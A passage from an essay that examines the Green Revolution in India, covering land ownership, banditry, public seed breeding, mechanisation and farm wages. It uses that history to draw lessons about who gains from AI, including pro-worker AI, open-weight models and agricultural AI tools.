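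This is a serious objection, because a general effect of landlord rule should not depend on one disputed region. It is also uncertain when the gap began. Kapur and Kim (2006), in *British Colonial Institutions and Economic Development in India*, found that areas without landlords were already doing better before independence, so the seed may have widened a gap that already existed.

### Banditry

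Dasgupta has also studied what happened when the rural poor gained less than landowners. *Technological Change, Inequality, and Social Unrest* presents the Green Revolution as a source of lessons for an age of AI and robots. Dasgupta combined estimates of HYV adoption in each district with digitised crime records to study dacoity, which Indian law defines as robbery by five or more people. The data cover the same districts over time, so Dasgupta could check whether dacoity grew more where HYVs spread more.

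Dasgupta concluded that the new seed had contributed to a wave of banditry. The link between the two appeared mainly in former zamindari districts. Dasgupta suggests this is probably because less of the gain there reached workers as higher wages. This is plausible, since a labourer who asks for more pay has few other employers to turn to when a few families own most of the land. The banditry would then be partly a protest by people who could see the harvests growing but were getting little from them.

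The same pattern could have other causes. Banditry could have risen because better harvests gave bandits more to steal, even if labourers were also getting richer. Banerjee and Iyer found fewer schools and health centres in former landlord districts, and if policing was weak there too, robbery would have been easier. Police records also miss many crimes. Dasgupta's explanation would be much more convincing with evidence that wages rose less in the zamindari districts where banditry increased most.

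An earlier version of the paper, *Weapons of the Weak* (2021), adds that left-wing parties, which were the most likely to redistribute land, did not win more votes where the new crops spread. Dasgupta infers that people turned to violence because they lacked the political power to get redistribution through elections. Ladejinsky had hoped that the rural poor would vote for their own interests, but the parties of commercial farmers benefited instead.

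### Who owns the land now

*Land Inequality in India* (Bharti, Blakeslee and Malik, 2026) gives the most detailed picture so far of land ownership in rural India. It uses a 2011 census of about 270,000 villages in ten large states, home to some 650 million people. In the average village, 46 percent of households owned no farmland. The Gini index for land, which is 0 when every household owns the same amount and 100 when one household owns everything, averaged 71. It falls to 46 when landless households are left out, so much of the inequality is between households with land and those without.

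*Land Inequality in India* (2026), WID.world's summary of the study, reports that the richest 10 percent of households own 44 percent of the land and the richest 1 percent own 18 percent. In Punjab, where farmers adopted the new wheat earliest and most completely, 73 percent of households are landless, the highest share in the ten states.

The study cannot show that the seed caused the situation in Punjab, because it covers a single year, 45 years after the seed arrived, and has no matching figures from before. A household without farmland might also belong to a teacher or shopkeeper rather than a labourer. Bharti and colleagues mention older district-level surveys in which land inequality persisted over several decades, which suggests that much of the inequality may predate the seed.

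The study provides better evidence about other causes of land inequality. Bharti and colleagues compared villages on either side of old administrative borders and found that the Gini index was 3 to 4 points higher on the zamindari side. This supports the view that colonial land systems still matter, whatever their effect on yields. Villages served by government canals had an index nearly 1 point higher. Land inequality was also greater where the soil and climate were better for farming, because owners of more than 10 hectares held more of the land and small farmers held less.

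That last finding fits the critics' belief that more productive land attracts richer owners. But good soil and rainfall existed long before 1966, so families had generations to accumulate the best fields. The seed raised productivity within a few years, in a country where people rarely sold land. Natural advantages, colonial history and access to markets together explain only 18 percent of the differences between villages.

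### A larger share and a larger income

The main reply to the critics is that owners can take a larger share while labourers also become better off. Prahladachar concluded that the new seed widened the gap between owners and the landless but also created work, and that without the seed, population growth would probably have made labourers poorer.

Wage data partly support this reply. Deepak Lal found that farm wages, after inflation, stagnated or fell in eight of India's 15 states between 1956-57 and 1964-65, then rose enough by 1970-71 to make up for the decline. Other economists using different wage records reached conflicting results, and a national rise in wages is not enough to show that the seed raised them, because many districts barely used it.

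Prahladachar also argued that unequal access to water and credit, rather than the seed, was to blame for unequal gains. Critics such as Byres and Griffin could accept most of this, because they did not think the seed itself was harmful. They were predicting what would happen when it reached villages where a few families controlled the water and credit, and it makes little difference to that prediction whether the seed or the unequal access is to blame.

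The main disagreement is over whether the seed raised labourers' living standards. To find out, researchers would need to follow the same families, including landless ones, from before 1966, both in districts well suited to the seed and in similar districts that were not. They would need to record how many days people worked, what they earned per day and what they paid for food. Rents and land prices in the same villages would show what owners gained. If labourers in the well-suited districts did no better than those elsewhere, the strongest version of the critics' case would be right. If they did better but rents rose even faster, the critics would still be right that landowners gained most, but wrong that labourers gained nothing.

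The existing surveys only partly meet these needs. The household data that Batabyal describes begin in 1971, after the seed had spread, and follow farm families. The government's rural labour enquiries go back further and include the landless, but each round covered different households. A labourer who left for the city would be missing from the next round, whether the move was a success or an act of desperation.

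### Ownership and AI

If the critics' argument holds for AI, access to the technology matters less than ownership of whatever remains scarce once everyone has it. That could be computer chips, electricity, private data or a large base of customers. Suppose self-employed translators with cheap AI tools find most of their customers through one online platform. The platform's owner can raise the commission and keep much of what the translators save. The translators are then in the same position as the tenants bidding for an irrigated field.

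The comparison depends on how long the scarcity lasts. Irrigated land in India stayed scarce for decades. Manufacturers can add chips faster, and a rival may be able to build a competing platform in a few years, which would shrink the first owner's profit. Control of data that nobody else can collect, or of customers who cannot easily leave, would be much closer to owning land.

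## The view that public control of the technology decided who gained

The critics explained who gained mainly by who owned the land, but another explanation emphasizes who developed the seed. Governments and charitable foundations paid for the breeding, chose which problems breeders worked on, and let farmers copy the seed. On this view, poor people gained as much as they did because breeders worked on the problems of crowded countries with little land, and because nobody needed to profit from the seed.

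Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist, applied this view to AI in a 2020 essay for Project Syndicate. A few American and Chinese companies pay for most AI research, he wrote, and their business models lead them to automate tasks. Most developing countries' main economic advantage is cheap labour, which software that replaces workers would erode. Acemoglu called for "a Green Revolution for AI", in which rich countries would steer research towards tools that help workers, while developing countries would make their own plans, with money and coordination from bodies such as the United Nations. He suggested using AI in education and health care, and to advise farmers and small manufacturers.

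Acemoglu was right that companies did not lead the breeding of the new wheat and rice, but less accurate in saying that most of the intellectual leadership came from developing countries. An American, Peter Jennings, made the cross that led to the rice variety IR8, and another American, Henry Beachell, selected the plant that became IR8. Acemoglu credited the variety to two Indian scientists, S. K. De Datta and Gurdev Khush, working with Western researchers. De Datta ran field trials, and Khush joined the institute in 1967, the year after it released IR8. India's new wheat also came from abroad, although Indian scientists bred it further.

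India needed the freedom and the skilled staff to adapt the technology but did not have to invent it, which affects the lesson for AI.

### Tools that help workers

Acemoglu's later magazine essay, "Will AI replace workers? Not if we build it right", explains in more detail what kind of AI he wants. The Humanist Review's *People & Technology* (2026) lists it in the magazine's first issue, dated June. In October 2026, IANS's *AI discussion should focus on ‘pro-worker’ systems to avoid widening inequality* (2026) reported on the essay, calling it a new paper. Microsoft AI funds the magazine, according to The Library Project's *The Humanist Review of AI, Issue 01*, although the essay criticises the business models of large technology companies.

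In the essay, Acemoglu describes a hard-to-break cycle in which businesses expect developers to offer only automation tools and plan around those, so developers see little demand for anything else and build more of the same. Huxiu's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the essay, summarises his remedies: equal tax rates on labour and capital, subsidies for demonstration projects, a tax on digital advertising and a market for high-quality data created by experts. One of his examples is software that predicts where pupils will have difficulty, so that a teacher can help them sooner.

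In the longer paper behind the essay, *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue that companies invest too little in AI that works alongside people, partly because of a "pro-automation ideology". They define a pro-worker technology as one that makes human skills and expertise more valuable. A technology can make workers better at their existing tasks, improve machines, automate tasks, let less skilled people do an expert's work or create new tasks for people. They consider only the last of these unambiguously good for workers.

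Other economists doubt that anyone can identify such technologies in advance. Gans complains in *wtf is pro worker ai* that the definition is unclear. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI* that the effect on workers depends on the economy rather than on the AI. Suppose a tool lets each translator do twice as much work, and the price of translation falls. If customers respond by ordering only 20 percent more translation, the industry needs 40 percent fewer translators, even though the tool was meant to help them. If customers order three times as much, the industry needs 50 percent more translators.

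This is a good reason not to judge a tool by its designer's intentions. The direction of research still matters, because a tool that creates work only people can do is probably safer for workers than one that does the work they do now. Even so, governments would need to check what happened to jobs and pay, and change their plans if the results were bad.

Acemoglu's proposal also needs time, because governments would have to redirect research before employers have reorganised their work around automation. About two years before the essay, he estimated that AI would replace no more than 5 percent of human work within ten years. He expected AI to become able to do about 20 percent of the work in the American economy, and companies to automate about a quarter of that. He now acknowledges that models have improved much faster than he expected. If companies also adopt them faster, governments will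 have less time to redirect research.

### Why breeders tried to save land

The Green Revolution shows how research can take a direction that suits a poor country. Hayami and Ruttan (1984), in *The Green Revolution*, explain it by induced innovation, the idea that when an input becomes scarce and expensive, people have more reason to look for ways to use less of it. By this theory, a country with little land and many workers will tend to develop better seed and fertiliser, which produce more grain per hectare, while a country with plenty of land and few workers will tend to develop machines.

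In Asia, population growth was making land scarcer while fertiliser was getting cheaper. Seeds that yielded more grain when fertilised let farmers make up for the shortage of land by using more fertiliser. Hayami and Ruttan also expected land-saving technology to reduce inequality if it needed more labour, because labourers would then receive a larger share of the harvest and landowners a smaller one.

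However, scarcity did not produce the new seed automatically. Hayami and Ruttan compared the price of nitrogen fertiliser with the price of rice in several countries. The figures below give the price of one tonne of nitrogen in tonnes of milled rice, alongside yields of unmilled rice.

| Country and years | Tonnes of rice per tonne of nitrogen | Yield (tonnes per ha) |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1883–87 | 10.7 | 2.6 |
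| Japan, 1923–27 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| India, 1955–57 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| India, 1963–65 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| India, 1975–77 | 2.8 | 1.9 |

By the early 1960s, fertiliser was cheaper relative to rice in India than it had been in Japan in the 1920s, but Indian farmers harvested less than half as much rice per hectare as Japanese farmers had. Hayami and Ruttan argue that this was because Japan had spent decades breeding rice that responded to fertiliser, while India had not. Between 1963–65 and 1975–77 the relative price of fertiliser in India hardly changed, but yields rose by about a quarter as the new varieties spread.

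The comparison probably exaggerates the importance of the seed, because many Indian rice fields also lacked reliable irrigation. Even so, it explains why cheap fertiliser was not enough.

The research had to be public because a farmer with two hectares would gain far too little from a better variety to pay for breeding it. Farmers as a group would gain enormously, but a private breeder could not easily collect the money from them. Hayami and Ruttan concluded that the research became possible only when governments or foundations saw the opportunity and paid for it. The cost was fairly modest because breeders in Japan, the United States and other temperate countries had already developed similar rice that could be adapted to the tropics.

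### Technology made for somewhere else

Induced innovation can also work against poor countries. Most research happens in rich countries, where labour is expensive, so it tends to produce machines that save labour. In the 1970s and 1980s economists called such machines "inappropriate technology" when they reached countries with many workers and little capital. A combine harvester that pays for itself in Kansas may be a waste of money in a district where reapers earn very little. Seeds can be inappropriate too, since a variety bred for a temperate climate may fail in a tropical one.

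Acemoglu considers AI a classic example of inappropriate technology. His reasoning about incentives is convincing, because an American company has more to gain from automating a job at an American salary than one at an Indian salary. But workers in the older examples had some protection, because employers in poor countries often didn't buy expensive machines, such as tractors, that cost more than the labour they would have saved. Software can cost so little per task that employers have reason to use it even where wages are low, so an inappropriate AI system could spread quickly.

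### Who bred the seeds and who could copy them

Several public and charitable bodies bred the new varieties. The Ford and Rockefeller foundations set up the International Rice Research Institute in 1960. Hayami and Ruttan also name the Indian Council of Agricultural Research, a college and a government bureau in the Philippines, and Japanese breeders working in Malaysia on an aid programme. ADT-27, one of the varieties they list, came from an Indian research station at Aduthurai, in the rice-growing region of Thanjavur. India's new agricultural universities also bred varieties, and the one in Punjab released the popular wheat Kalyan Sona in 1967.

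Other public bodies multiplied the seed. A breeder can supply only a little pure seed, so somebody has to grow it for several seasons before there is enough to sell. India created the National Seeds Corporation for this in 1963 and passed a law on seed quality in 1966. From the 1970s many states had their own seed corporations.

Farmers did much to spread the new varieties themselves. Wheat and rice mostly pollinate themselves, so the grain a farmer keeps from one harvest grows into nearly the same plant the next year. Suppose farmers sow 100 kilos of wheat per hectare and harvest three tonnes. The 18,000 tonnes of seed that India imported for the 1966/67 crop would sow 180,000 hectares. If farmers kept the whole harvest for seed, they could sow 5.4 million hectares a year later. They ate or sold much of it, but saving seed helps to explain how the new wheat could cover millions of hectares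 within a few years.

A farmer could also get seed from a neighbour in return for grain or a favour, without a bank loan or a visit to an official. India gave plant breeders no exclusive rights over their varieties until 2001, and its law from that year still lets farmers save, exchange and sell seed, though not sell it under a brand name. This removed one barrier to small farmers sharing in the gains. They still had to pay for fertiliser and water, over which public institutions had much less control. Hayami and Ruttan attribute the fall in fertiliser prices to more productive chemical industries in rich countries.

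### The farmers who had to wait

Public control did much less for farmers without irrigation. Dalrymple's figures imply that in South and East Asia in the 1970s, irrigated rice land was about six times as likely to be planted with the new varieties as unirrigated rice land. In India, high-yielding varieties covered about 36 percent of the wheat land in 1970-71 but only 15 percent of the rice land, much of which depended on the monsoon.

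Dryland farmers also grew crops such as sorghum and pearl millet. The international institute for these crops, ICRISAT, opened near Hyderabad in 1972, twelve years after the rice institute. Indian public breeders had started earlier, releasing a hybrid sorghum in 1964 and a hybrid pearl millet in 1965. But seed saved from a hybrid does not grow into the same plant, so farmers had to buy new seed every year. Disease badly damaged the hybrid millet in the early 1970s.

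Part of the reason was biological. Hayami and Ruttan point out that traditional varieties were the best available technology where water was uncertain and weeds grew thickly, because they had survived those conditions for generations. Breeding better varieties for dry land was harder, and each new variety would help a smaller area because dry regions differ so much from one another.

Politics also shaped who gained, because the government chose to start with districts that already had water. A private seed company would probably have made the same choice, since farmers with irrigation had more money to spend. The Indian record therefore better supports a limited version of this view. Public ownership helped small farmers get the seed where it grew well, but it did not lead officials to put the poorest places first.

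### Who controls an AI model

Most farmers could treat the new wheat as their own once they had a sack of it. Whether users can do the same with AI depends partly on how its developer releases it. A proprietary model stays on computers its owner controls. Customers pay to use it, and the owner can raise the price, change the model or cut them off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with suitable computers can then run a copy and adapt it, for example to a local language.

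Open weights resemble saved seed, because a copy costs almost nothing and works as well as the original. Running the copy still takes chips and electricity, just as growing the seed took water and fertiliser.

The larger difference is that public breeders kept releasing new wheat varieties as the fungus that causes rust evolved to attack the old ones, whereas many open-weight models come from companies, which can decide to keep their next models private. A government that relies on open weights can keep using the model it has, but it cannot choose what developers work on next. That is the choice Acemoglu most wanted developing countries to make for themselves.

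### The argument over farm AI in India

Indian economists are now asking the same questions about AI on farms. *India needs a human- and farmer-centred model of agricultural AI*, an opinion article from the National Council of Applied Economic Research in Delhi, discusses who will capture the gains if AI makes Indian farms more productive. If an AI adviser helps thousands of farmers grow more of the same crop, the crop's price may fall. If the advice works only with one company's products, that company can charge more for them. An online platform that has data on the state of every crop and controls access to buyers can take a further share.

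NCAER recommends that the government provide shared data, common standards and affordable computing so that start-ups, universities and cooperatives can build their own tools. It wants farmers to have rights over data about their fields and officials to judge projects by farm incomes instead of the number of registered users. It also warns that AI cannot replace irrigation, storage, credit or roads. These precautions are sensible, but they rest on economic reasoning rather than measurements of what existing tools have done.

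Ajay Banga, the president of the World Bank, is more optimistic. *AI can empower India's farmers, says World Bank chief* (IANS, October 2026) reported his case for "small AI", his term for predictive tools that need much less computing power than large language models. His example comes from Uttar Pradesh, where the Bank has worked with Google on a tool for women farmers who cannot read. A farmer speaks into a basic phone and points its camera at a diseased leaf. The tool names the disease and offers an insecticide for 25 rupees, which she can order from the local cooperative by pressing a button.

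This could help a farmer who would otherwise guess or ask a shopkeeper. It also shows why NCAER worries about control, because the tool that diagnoses the disease is also used to sell the treatment. A seller who controlled the tool would have a reason to recommend more insecticide than the crop needed. If the farmers own the cooperative, they may share in the profit. Banga gave no figures on how often the diagnoses are correct or whether harvests and incomes have risen.

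Banga also said that large language models could affect a third of jobs in rich countries, a single-digit percentage in middle-income countries and none in low-income ones, which mostly lack the computing power, energy, data, skilled staff and capital the models need. These shortages are a good reason to expect few poor countries to build large models, but a weaker one to expect no effect on jobs. People can use a model over the internet, and foreign customers can use one to replace work they now buy from poorer countries.

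The best-measured results come from an older public scheme that gives farmers advice based on data but doesn't use AI. In 2015 the government began issuing Soil Health Cards, which tell farmers how much fertiliser to use. Vedamurthy and colleagues cite a national survey of 3,600 farmers in which 82 percent knew of the scheme but only 48 percent said they had followed the advice. Laboratories often produced results too late to guide farmers' decisions, and each soil sample covered several farms. More farmers followed the advice when a trained adviser explained it.

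Newer public systems are larger but incomplete. Vedamurthy and colleagues report that by 2024-25 the government had mapped 253 million plots and given 60 million farmers a digital identity. Developers still had to negotiate for data state by state, and government agencies kept most high-resolution satellite monitoring to themselves. Farmers could copy publicly bred wheat without permission, but public farm data can help them in the same way only if officials release it in a form others can use.

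## Whether the new farming used more labour or less

Landless labourers had no fields to sow, so they did not benefit directly from being able to copy the seed freely. Apart from cheaper food, they gained only if farmers needed more of their work. It is hard to tell whether farmers did, because HYVs increased the work on each hectare while tractors and several other machines reduced it, and many farmers ended up using both.

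### The work that the seeds created

With the new rice, farmers prepared the seedbed more carefully and planted seedlings in lines instead of scattering seed by hand. They weeded more, applied fertiliser and pesticide, and managed the water more closely. The larger crop took longer to cut, carry and thresh. Where earlier ripening or dry-season irrigation allowed a second crop, the work increased further.

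Osmani reports that in Bangladesh, replacing traditional seed with high-yielding varieties could raise labour per acre by 40 to 50 percent. Surveys there found that where total labour rose by 35 to 40 percent, hired labour could rise by 50 to 80 percent. For example, if a farm used 60 days of family labour and 40 days of hired labour, a 40 percent rise in the total and a 70 percent rise in hired labour would bring hired labour to 68 days and family labour to 72, an increase of only 20 percent for the family.

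Hired labour rose faster than family labour because the extra work was concentrated at transplanting and harvest, when families were already working as hard as they could and had to hire most of the additional help. Families who were earning more may also have chosen to work a little less. Researchers found the same pattern in many parts of Asia, including India.

The size of the increase in labour depended on what farmers had grown before. The new rice mostly replaced traditional rice or went onto land that had lain fallow. A Bangladeshi farmer who switched to it from jute would have hired fewer people, because jute takes more labour than most of the new rice.

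The Indian figures from North Arcot are much lower. Hazell and Ramasamy found that the new rice there used only about 5 to 10 percent more labour per hectare than improved local varieties, which probably received more care than traditional seed. If their figure is typical of Indian rice, a small number of machines would have offset the extra labour on each hectare.

### What each machine did

Pumps save labour by ending the long hours of lifting water from wells, but they also create work by letting farmers plant HYVs or grow a crop in the dry season. Osmani concludes that in South Asia mechanised irrigation clearly created more work than it saved. But in the North Arcot villages that Hazell and Ramasamy's team resurveyed, farmers did not grow more crops per year after pumps spread, so the pumps seem mainly to have saved labour. Those villages had gained less new irrigation than others in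 the district.

Tractors caused a much longer argument. Binswanger (1978), in *The economics of tractors in South Asia*, called the debate one of the "most virulent and emotional" about the choice of technology in poor countries. He collected farm surveys from nearly every farming zone of the subcontinent, many of them in unpublished theses, and presented their results in comparable form. The crucial question was whether tractors helped farmers grow more. A farmer who ploughs faster might fit in another crop, and harvesting it could make up for the lost ploughing work.

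Drawing on Binswanger and later reviewers, Osmani concludes that this rarely happened in South Asia. The first tractors had no significant effect on yields almost anywhere, and little effect on the number of crops per year. One exception was in Ahmad's thesis comparing tractor and bullock farms, which found that tractors led to more crops per year but not higher yields.

*Gendering Technological Change* (Afridi, Bishnu and Mahajan, 2020) cites a review of 24 studies, 22 of which found that farms with tractors used less labour per hectare than farms with draught animals. In 12 studies, the farms with tractors used at least 50% less.

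These comparisons do not isolate the tractor's effect, because farmers who could afford one differed from their neighbours in other ways. *Farm Tractorization, Fertilizer Use and Productivity of Mexican Wheat in Pakistan* (Salam, 1981) found higher wheat yields on tractor farms, but those farms also used more fertiliser. The same problem affects measurements of labour. Large farms tended to use less labour per hectare even without tractors, which would make tractors appear to save more labour than they did. Extra fertiliser would hide part of the saving, because it creates work at harvest.

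Mechanical threshers separate grain from straw, a job that labourers had done by hand or with animals, often for a share of the grain. In North Arcot, much of the extra hired work that came with the new rice was in harvesting and threshing, so the machines removed some of the work that the new seed had created. The conference slides *Gender and Mechanization* (Afridi, Bishnu and Mahajan, 2024) mention evidence that machine threshing was light enough for women and children to take over from men.

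A combine harvester cuts and threshes in a single pass, so it can eliminate most of the hired work at harvest. According to Afridi and colleagues, combines make up only about a tenth of India's mechanical harvesting equipment. That share understates their importance, because one combine can harvest far more land than a small reaping machine.

Herbicides also take away work that the seeds had increased, because they replace hand weeding. Lipton and Longhurst, the economists who described the "MV-poverty mystery", listed herbicides and threshing machines among the innovations that were reducing the demand for labour as HYVs spread.

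### Women and weeding

Recent research shows that women in India lost more work to tractors than men did, even though men do most of the ploughing. This is because ploughing by machine can change what work is needed later in the season.

The best causal evidence comes from a randomised trial in the southern state of Karnataka. Caunedo and Kala (2022), in *Mechanizing Agriculture*, studied about 7,100 farmers in 190 villages during the 2019 season. A lottery gave some farmers vouchers for renting machines, worth about a third of the machine hours an average farmer used in a season. Farmers with vouchers rented machines for about 1.4 more hours per acre, all of it to prepare the land. The table shows the days worked per acre on farms without vouchers and how the vouchers changed that number.

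| Workers | Days per acre without a voucher | Change with a voucher |
|---|---|---|
| Men of the family | 14.5 | 2.3 fewer |
| Women of the family | 9.0 | 1.5 fewer |
| Hired men | 27.8 | no clear change |
| Hired women | 38.0 | 4.4 fewer |

Nearly all the work that hired women lost was in the stages after land preparation, when almost nobody used machines. Deep, repeated ploughing kills weeds, and weeding in this region is largely women's work. In the survey, 73 percent of households said that hired women weeded by hand on their farm, while 35 percent said that hired men did.

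The farm families did better. Their income from outside farming rose by 3.6 percent, mostly in households that already had such income. Their harvests did not clearly change. The pandemic cut the final survey short at about 5,500 households, but the farmers surveyed had used their vouchers at the same rate as those who were missed, so the missing households probably do not distort the results.

A nationwide study points the same way. In *Gender and mechanization*, Afridi, Bishnu and Mahajan (2023) estimated that a 10 percent increase in mechanised tilling between 1999 and 2011 reduced women's farm labour by 5 percent. Women did not find more work outside farming to make up for the loss.

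Afridi and colleagues compared women's work in districts with different soils. Loamy soil suits deep ploughing better than clay does, so farmers in loamy districts had more reason to mechanise. Simply comparing districts with many and few tractors would not have shown the effect of mechanisation, because farmers may buy tractors where workers are already leaving.

This method fails if soil affects women's work in some other way, for instance by making farms more fertile. Afridi and colleagues therefore checked data from before the rapid spread of machines and found no significant link between loamy soil and women's farm work, wages or crop yields. They also found that the decline in women's work was concentrated in weeding. Men in the family also worked less, but farmers hired more men, so men's total labour did not fall.

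The direction of the effect is better established than its size. In the 2020 version of their paper, Afridi and colleagues estimated that a one-percentage-point increase in mechanised tilling reduced women's labour per hectare by 0.7 percent, but the figure in the 2024 slides is 2.4 percent. All of these estimates also come from decades after the new seed arrived. The seed probably increased women's work in the fields when it first spread, and tractors later took some of that work away.

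### Did the seeds make machines necessary?

Byres, the Marxist critic of the Green Revolution, thought the new seeds would inevitably lead farmers to mechanise. A farmer growing two crops may have only a short time to clear one and sow the next, just when other farmers also need labourers. He expected rich farmers to buy machines for this reason, eventually eliminating the extra work the seeds had created.

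Osmani replied that if farmers bought tractors for their speed, farms with tractors should have had higher yields or grown more crops. Most studies found neither, so he suspected that tractors were profitable mainly because governments made them cheap through low import duties, subsidies and easy loans. Griffin had called these "political prices".

Evidence from Bangladesh and Sri Lanka supports Osmani's view. Farmers in Bangladesh adopted the new rice with few tractors. In Sri Lanka, tractors already ploughed 36 percent of the rice land in the main season of 1961/62, about a decade before the new rice arrived. The push for tractors had come from a Marxist agriculture minister who wanted large collective farms, not from landowners trying to profit from better seed.

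In rich countries, farmers mostly mechanised to replace workers who were leaving for better jobs. Bhattarai, Joshi and colleagues found in *The evolution of tractorization in India's low-wage economy* that tractors spread in India while wages were still low and most of the workforce was still in farming. India had 100,000 tractors in 1970, 1 million in 1990 and 6 million in 2011, according to Afridi and colleagues. From 2000, a government scheme paid 25 to 50 percent of the price of farm equipment.

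Subsidies may not be the whole explanation, though. The Karnataka trial suggests that a tractor can also reduce the time a family spends supervising workers, which would not show up in yields or in the number of crops. Some farmers might have been willing to pay full price for that benefit.

### From labour demand to wages

How much a change in labour demand affects pay depends on how employers and workers respond to it. Economists often use this approximation:

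Percentage change in wage = (shift in labour demand − shift in labour supply) / (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)

The shift in labour demand is the percentage by which employers want more labour at the old wage. The shift in labour supply is the percentage by which people offer more labour at that wage, for example because the population has grown. When the wage rises by 1 percent, the demand elasticity is the percentage by which employers reduce the labour they want, and the supply elasticity is the percentage by which people offer more.

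Suppose new seeds raise labour demand by 40 percent, labour supply grows by 10 percent, and the wage elasticities of demand and supply are both 0.5. The wage then rises by (40 − 10) / (0.5 + 0.5), or 30 percent. The higher wage reduces the growth in labour demand by 15 percentage points, so total work grows by 25 percent.

If machines remove half of the increase in labour demand from the seeds, demand rises by only 20 percent, the wage by 10 percent and total work by 15 percent. The wage increase shrinks by two-thirds, more than the increase in demand, because employers must absorb the same growth in labour supply with or without the machines. If supply had grown by 20 percent, pay would not have risen at all.

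Under the formula, wages can also rise when farmers want less labour, provided that the supply of labour falls by more. This seems to have happened in North Arcot. Between the early 1970s and the early 1980s, pay for the main farm tasks rose by about 20 percent for men and about half as much for women, after inflation. Yet Hazell and Ramasamy found that the average rice farm used 11 percent less hired labour, including workers attached to one employer, in 1983/84 than ten years earlier.

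They concluded that fewer people must have been offering to work on farms. Large farmers' families had almost stopped working for other people, with their yearly farm wages falling from 228 to 47 rupees at constant prices. Other villagers were producing milk, finding work outside farming or leaving the area. Landless labourers could therefore earn more even though there was less hired work overall.

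Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, real farm wages rose in several parts of India and fell in none, although the workforce was growing. Osmani thought this would be difficult to explain if farmers had wanted less hired labour. But the rise in wages does not prove that the new farming created more work, because other jobs may have drawn people away from farm work, as they did in North Arcot.

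### Migrants to Punjab

The new wheat and rice created a great deal of seasonal work in Punjab, and farmers there also hired labourers from Bihar and eastern Uttar Pradesh, much poorer areas to the east.

Migration makes labour supply more elastic, because a small rise in pay attracts many more workers. In the invented case with machines, if the supply elasticity is 1.5 instead of 0.5, the wage rises by 5 percent instead of 10, but total work grows by 17.5 percent instead of 15. Local labourers get a smaller raise, and more of the gain goes to migrants.

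Critics thought farm wages in Punjab had risen too little given such large harvests. Osmani answered that migrants had held wages down while taking part of the gain home, and that wages in most other states had stagnated or fallen.

A man from Bihar who spent a few weeks harvesting in Punjab could earn money when there was little work in his own village. His absence also left one fewer person looking for work there, which may have helped those who stayed. Because some of the new seed's benefits reached Bihar, comparing wages in the two states will underestimate them. Households with nobody free to travel probably gained less.

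### Did owners evict their tenants?

Tenants had more to lose than labourers, because an owner could end their access to land. In 1969 Ladejinsky wrote that owners whose land had become more valuable preferred "to be rid of" their tenants. Many critics expected the seeds to cause mass evictions, as landlords took back their fields and farmed them with hired workers.

Osmani thought this reasoning incomplete. A better crop also raises the landlord's share, so he has no reason to evict a tenant unless he would now earn more with hired workers. Labourers on a daily wage have to be watched because, unlike tenants who keep part of the crop, they gain nothing from working carefully. The new seed needed more work and more careful work, so it should have made tenants more attractive to landlords.

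These invented figures, which leave out the cost of fertiliser, show how this could work. With the old seed, a tenant grows a crop worth 1,000 rupees and gives the owner half. Hired workers would grow a crop worth 950 rupees but cost 500 in wages and supervision, leaving the owner 450, so he keeps the tenant. With the new seed, the tenant grows a crop worth 1,600 rupees and the owner gets 800. Hired workers, now harder to supervise, would grow a crop worth 1,450 rupees and cost 750, leaving the owner 700, so he has even more reason to keep the tenant.

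A tractor can reverse this. Suppose the owner buys one and hired workers then produce output worth 1,500 rupees, while the tractor, wages and supervision together cost 600. The owner now earns 900 rupees without a tenant and 800 with one. Osmani accepted that this could happen. A tractor reduces the number of workers and makes their work more uniform, so they are easier to supervise. In the Mississippi Delta, sharecropping declined rapidly once machines replaced people who had picked cotton and corn by hand.

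There is good evidence that hired workers were hard to supervise. Early Indian surveys that Prahladachar reviewed found that larger farms generally planted the new rice on a smaller share of their rice land. The researchers thought this was mainly because labour was scarce and difficult to supervise. In the Karnataka trial, Caunedo and Kala found that men of the family supervised workers in 88 percent of households, while hired men did so in only 3 percent. With vouchers, each supervising family member oversaw about 6 percent more hired workers. According to a later summary of *Mechanizing Agriculture*, the savings in family labour were concentrated among members who supervised. The trial supports Osmani's view that machines weaken one of the main reasons for having tenants, though it did not test whether owners evicted them.

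Where tractors were rare, tenancy seems to have survived. In a Bangladeshi survey of the main season for HYVs, 35 percent of farmers growing them rented land, compared with 16 percent of those growing traditional seed. In West Bengal in the late 1970s, landlords lent tenants money for the new crops, often without interest, and shared the costs in nearly two-thirds of cases. This evidence counts against the idea that landlords routinely evicted tenants to grow the new seed themselves. It does not prove that the seed increased tenancy, since land suited to HYVs may have attracted tenants for other reasons.

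Punjab and Haryana had many tractors and many evictions, but according to Osmani, most of the evictions happened before the new seed arrived, which does not fit the critics' account. After independence, new laws promised tenants stronger rights, and owners took land back before tenants could claim those rights. Better irrigation also gave owners a reason to farm the land themselves. Similarly, landlords in Sri Lanka evicted tenants as much in the wet zone, where tractors were uncommon, as in the dry zone, where they were widespread. Both zones had new laws to protect tenants.

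Reverse tenancy, in which large and middle-sized farmers rent land from small owners, became prominent in Punjab and Haryana after the new seeds and tractors arrived. A tractor costs the same to buy whether it ploughs five hectares or fifteen, so its owner has a reason to look for more land. The small owner keeps the land, collects rent and can work elsewhere. Whether this is an improvement depends on what other work is available. Poor families who want to rent land also have to compete with neighbours who own tractors.

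Official tenancy figures are unreliable, so the new farming may have caused some unrecorded evictions. But the evidence that tractors took weeding work from women is much stronger than the evidence that the new seeds drove tenants off the land.

### The net effect of seeds and machines

Evidence on whether the new farming used more labour or less is mixed. In Punjab, Haryana and Uttar Pradesh, the most mechanised of the early Green Revolution states, labour per hectare fell. Osmani reports that total farm labour still rose, because irrigation let farmers harvest more hectares over the year. For example, if each hectare of crop takes 10 percent less labour but farmers harvest 30 percent more hectares, total labour rises by 17 percent.

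Village studies in the mechanised parts of India differed on whether total labour use rose or fell, but generally found that farmers hired more labour. By the 1980s, however, rising output in Punjab and Haryana was creating very little additional work.

The result was worse in North Arcot, where labour per hectare of farmland fell by 14 percent between 1973/74 and 1983/84, and total labour on the average rice farm fell from 401 to 386 days a year. Labour fell even though farmers had switched land from groundnuts to rice, which takes more work. Hazell and Ramasamy attribute the decline to mechanised pumping and threshing. Most large farmers had planted HYVs before the first survey, so the comparison captures more of the effect of the machines than of the seeds.

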